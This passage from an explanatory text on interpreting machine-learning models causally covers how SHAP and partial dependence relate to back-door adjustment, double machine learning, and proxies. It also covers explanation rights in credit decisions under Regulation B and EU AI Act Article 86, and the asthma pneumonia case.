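The simulation's formula shows how strong this confounding is. Raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50 per cent would raise a 50 per cent chance of renewal to about 54 per cent. One extra unit of product need, about one standard deviation, would directly raise that same 50 per cent chance to 78 per cent. The discount helps every customer a little, but larger discounts tend to go to customers with low need, and the model mostly picks up that association.

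| Input | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | No difference |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None (encountering a bug has a small negative effect) | Hidden product need |
| Discount | Negative | Small positive | Hidden product need |
| Ad spending | Positive | None | Usage and recent upgrades raise both |
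| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Interactions get part of the credit |

A finance department that only wants to forecast revenue can use this model unchanged, as long as customers and staff keep behaving as before. Problems arise if another team treats the scores as advice and cuts discounts or, worse, deliberately adds bugs.

### When a model's dependence equals an effect

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw it, a program sets the input X to a value x for every case in the data, leaves the other inputs C as recorded, and averages the outputs:

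partial dependence at x = (1/n) Σ f(x, cᵢ)

The sum runs over the n cases. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this has the same form as the adjustment for a measured confounder, known as Pearl's back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] · P(c)

The two agree if f gives the true average of Y for each combination of inputs and C meets the *back-door criterion*:

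1. C contains no effects of X, direct or indirect.
2. C blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Holding a common cause or an intermediate variable fixed blocks a path. A collider blocks it only if neither the collider nor any of its effects is in C.

The economy meets both conditions, because nothing in the graph affects it and it affects only renewal. The discount fails the second condition, because the path through product need stays open. Sales calls fail the first, because a call increases interactions, and holding interactions fixed removes that part of the call's effect.

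Ad spending meets both conditions, yet SHAP still gives it credit. The error comes from the model. Tree ensembles favour simple solutions, and ad spending summarises usage and upgrades so well that the model can use it in their place with little loss of accuracy. A model can therefore predict well and still be a poor estimate of the function needed for the adjustment.

At the diabetes clinic, partial dependence falls by 0.0067 for each gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, although breakfast has no effect on diabetes. The first condition fails because the glucose reading is an effect of breakfast.

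Checking the criterion requires a causal graph, or at least a good part of one. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not require the user to know how the inputs affect one another. The method switches a yes-or-no input on and off in the model, keeps the other inputs fixed and averages the change in output. The paper proves that a non-zero average identifies a direct cause of the outcome if the model is exact, no variable is hidden, no input is an effect of the outcome, and the data contain every dependence that the graph implies. An average of zero is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, because positive effects in some cases can cancel negative ones in others.

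If some causes are hidden, an input can also have a non-zero average because it is a *proxy*, an effect of a hidden cause. Cheng and colleagues accept proxies as substitutes for the hidden causes. That makes sense when checking whether a model has picked up something real, but not when planning an intervention. For example, the number of bugs reported is a proxy for product need, but increasing the number of reports would not increase the need.

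### Double machine learning

If the data include all the confounders, a method designed to estimate effects can often succeed where the predictive model fails. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the treatment (the input whose effect we want) from the confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual treatment.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and subtract in the same way.
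3. Regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the treatment. The slope is the estimated average effect.

The first two models should make predictions for cases they were not trained on, because a flexible model can fit the noise in its training cases.

A simplified version of the discount problem shows why this works. Let N be product need, D the discount and Y a renewal score, all measured from their averages:

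D = −N + V

Y = 2N + 0.5D + noise

N and V are independent, and each has variance 1. The true effect of the discount is 0.5. The covariance of Y and D is −1 and the variance of D is 2, so the plain slope of Y on D is −0.5.

Suppose the company has measured N. The best prediction of D from N is −N, which leaves a remainder of V. The best prediction of Y from N is 1.5N, which leaves 0.5V + noise. Regressing the second remainder on the first gives a slope of 0.5, the true effect. V is the part of the discount that doesn't depend on need, perhaps due to a salesperson's mood that day, and it works like a small accidental experiment.

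In the simulated business, the method corrects the interpretation of ad spending, whose two confounders are both in the data. It finds no evidence that ad spending has an effect (P = 0.85). This doesn't prove that the effect is zero. The test may not be very sensitive, because usage and upgrades determine ad spending almost completely and leave little variation from which to estimate an effect.

Double machine learning still estimates a large negative effect for the discount, because nobody has recorded product need and the other inputs contain only partial information about it. Suppose the company in the simplified version has only a rough measure of need, equal to N plus independent noise of variance 1. Adjusting for it moves the estimate from −0.5 to about −0.17, which still has the wrong sign.

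The SHAP package can show which inputs carry overlapping information about the outcome, which helps to find measured confounders such as usage, but it can't reveal hidden ones. Discount and bugs reported look fairly independent of the other inputs, but they are the two whose scores are wrong because of hidden need, with either the wrong sign or a nonzero value that should be zero.

Choosing what to adjust for also requires causal knowledge. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to include a doubtful variable, because an unnecessary one tends to hide or split a real effect, while leaving out a confounder tends to create a false effect. But this advice fails for colliders. If we use double machine learning to estimate the effect of breakfast on diabetes and adjust for the glucose reading, we get the same false effect as before, −0.0067 per gram. Without that adjustment, the estimate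 is correctly zero.

Randomising is the most dependable remedy for a hidden confounder. If the company assigned discounts by lot, D would no longer depend on need, and the plain slope in the simplified version would be 0.5. Dillon and colleagues mention partial substitutes for when this isn't possible, each of which needs its own assumptions. A company can randomly encourage some customers to try a feature, introduce a treatment in different groups at different times, or compare customers just above and just below an eligibility cut-off.

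### Hypotheses for science

An attribution can give scientists an inexpensive way to choose what to test. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, review 51 publications and find that some researchers regard this use as the main link between explanation tools and causality. A laboratory that lacks the resources to disable thousands of genes could begin with the ones a model relies on.

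An experiment on a gene that the model relies on also has to include genes the model could have used instead. If two genes predict a trait equally well but only gene A causes it, a model may still rely on gene B. Retraining can also change which of two correlated inputs ranks as more important. Before the experiment, the researchers should ask what could affect both each gene and the trait, and whether the trait could affect either gene. If they have measured the likely confounders, they can adjust for them to estimate each gene's effect. Disabling each gene separately would then show which one affects the trait.

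Zhao and Hastie give an example where such an experiment is hardly possible. They trained three kinds of model to predict house prices in 506 areas around Boston. The partial dependence of predicted price on air pollution was roughly flat up to a certain pollution level and then dropped, which does not fit the original 1978 study's assumption that house value changes smoothly with air quality. To interpret this result causally, Zhao and Hastie had to assume that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

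Comparing several models is an easy first check, because a pattern that depends on the choice of algorithm is a poor basis for a hypothesis. When Zhao and Hastie plotted fuel economy against acceleration for 398 car models, the direction of the effect differed between algorithms.

Some methods extract a set of causal equations from a trained network. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, considers these equations a starting point for a scientific explanation but expects them to often be wrong, because predictive models tend to ignore confounders and colliders and can violate physical laws such as conservation of energy. Networks built to find causal graphs also make mistakes. Buijsman describes one method that found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs, reversed it in 35, and found a false arrow in 95.

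### Reasons for refusing credit

Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying a loan as 0.70 + 0.02 × savings, with savings in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 0.80. An applicant with $2,000 scores 0.74, so the lender refuses the loan. "Savings too low" is an accurate reason, because the program would have approved the same applicant with $5,000.

Now a relative gives the applicant $3,000. The estimate rises to 0.80 and the lender approves the loan. Whether the applicant is actually more likely to repay depends on why savings predicted repayment. If savings help borrowers keep up payments after losing a job, the gift helps. If careful budgeting leads to both savings and repayment, and savings have no effect of their own, the chance of repayment is still 0.74. In that case, the lender's estimates would become too high if many applicants raised their savings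 this way. The lender's past records may look the same in either case.

Three questions that an applicant might ask therefore need different knowledge:

| Question | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Why did the program refuse me? | The program and a baseline for comparison |
| What could I do to get approved? | The program, and how my actions would change its inputs |
| What would make me likelier to repay? | The causes of repayment |

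The second question is only about the program's output, but knowing the program isn't enough to answer it. A better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets the number of years with the current employer. If the program uses both, the new job could lower the score. This case supports Karimi's argument that questions such as "How can I change my loan rejection?" need a causal model.

The law mostly concerns the first question. In the United States, Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, but the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary lets the lender choose a baseline by comparing the applicant with either the average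 applicant or applicants who only just passed. A lender could validly give "savings" as a reason even if savings have no effect on repayment.

In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on high-risk systems in most of the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if a human takes part in the decision. Article 86 does not require an explanation of what causes repayment either.

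Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left it unchanged but postponed both the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems until 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

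### Asthma and intensive care

In a case Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, a rule-learning algorithm produced a pneumonia model that made asthma look protective. Zhao and Hastie explain that patients with asthma received better care because an existing policy admitted them directly to intensive care. The algorithm's rule about asthma reflected the result of that policy rather than a biological effect of asthma.

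Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of asthma patients would die on an ordinary ward but only 5 per cent in intensive care, and that 10 per cent of other patients die on an ordinary ward. The records then show a death rate of 5 per cent with asthma and 10 per cent without. This difference could even be a real causal effect of asthma under the old policy, since having asthma got patients into intensive care. But a doctor who is deciding whom to admit needs a different quantity:

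P(death | asthma, do(ordinary ward)) = 20 per cent

If a hospital sent every asthma patient to intensive care, its records contain no cases from which to estimate how these patients would fare without it. Partial dependence and double machine learning can't provide that estimate from the records, however many patients the hospital has. The doctors would need evidence from hospitals with a different policy, or medical knowledge about how asthma affects the lungs.

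Finding that the model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma was still useful. Doctors could see from this, without estimating any causal effect, that the model was unsafe for deciding admissions.

### When facts about the model are enough

Many uses of attribution are like this last step. An auditor can test whether a lending program reacts to postcodes by changing the postcode and rerunning the program. Knowing what causes repayment would not answer that question. Dillon and colleagues recommend SHAP for explaining what a model does and for diagnosing problems with it.

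Carloni and colleagues list four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify decisions, to control a system's behaviour, to improve it, and to discover relationships in the data. Discovery is the most likely to require claims about causes in the world. An engineer looking for a fault needs an accurate description of the program, and a "corrected" score that hid the model's reliance on bug reports would make the fault harder to find.

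Knowing some of the causes can help people audit a model even if nobody knows the full causal graph. If two models are equally accurate, Cheng and colleagues suggest trusting the one whose important inputs better match what experts know. An image classifier that relies mainly on the background would fail this check. The comparison suits tasks where the inputs cause the answer, unlike clinical diagnosis.

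Janzing and colleagues hold that explaining a program requires only the knowledge that its inputs cause its output, while Karimi argues that explanations lack rigour without a causal model. They disagree less than they seem to, because for questions about a program's weights or architecture, Karimi means the program's own causal model, which a developer can read from the code. An auditor can report that postcodes influence a lender's decisions without knowing why postcodes predict repayment. The reason matters when somebody has to decide whether that influence is justified, or wants to know whether helping people move would make them more likely to repay.
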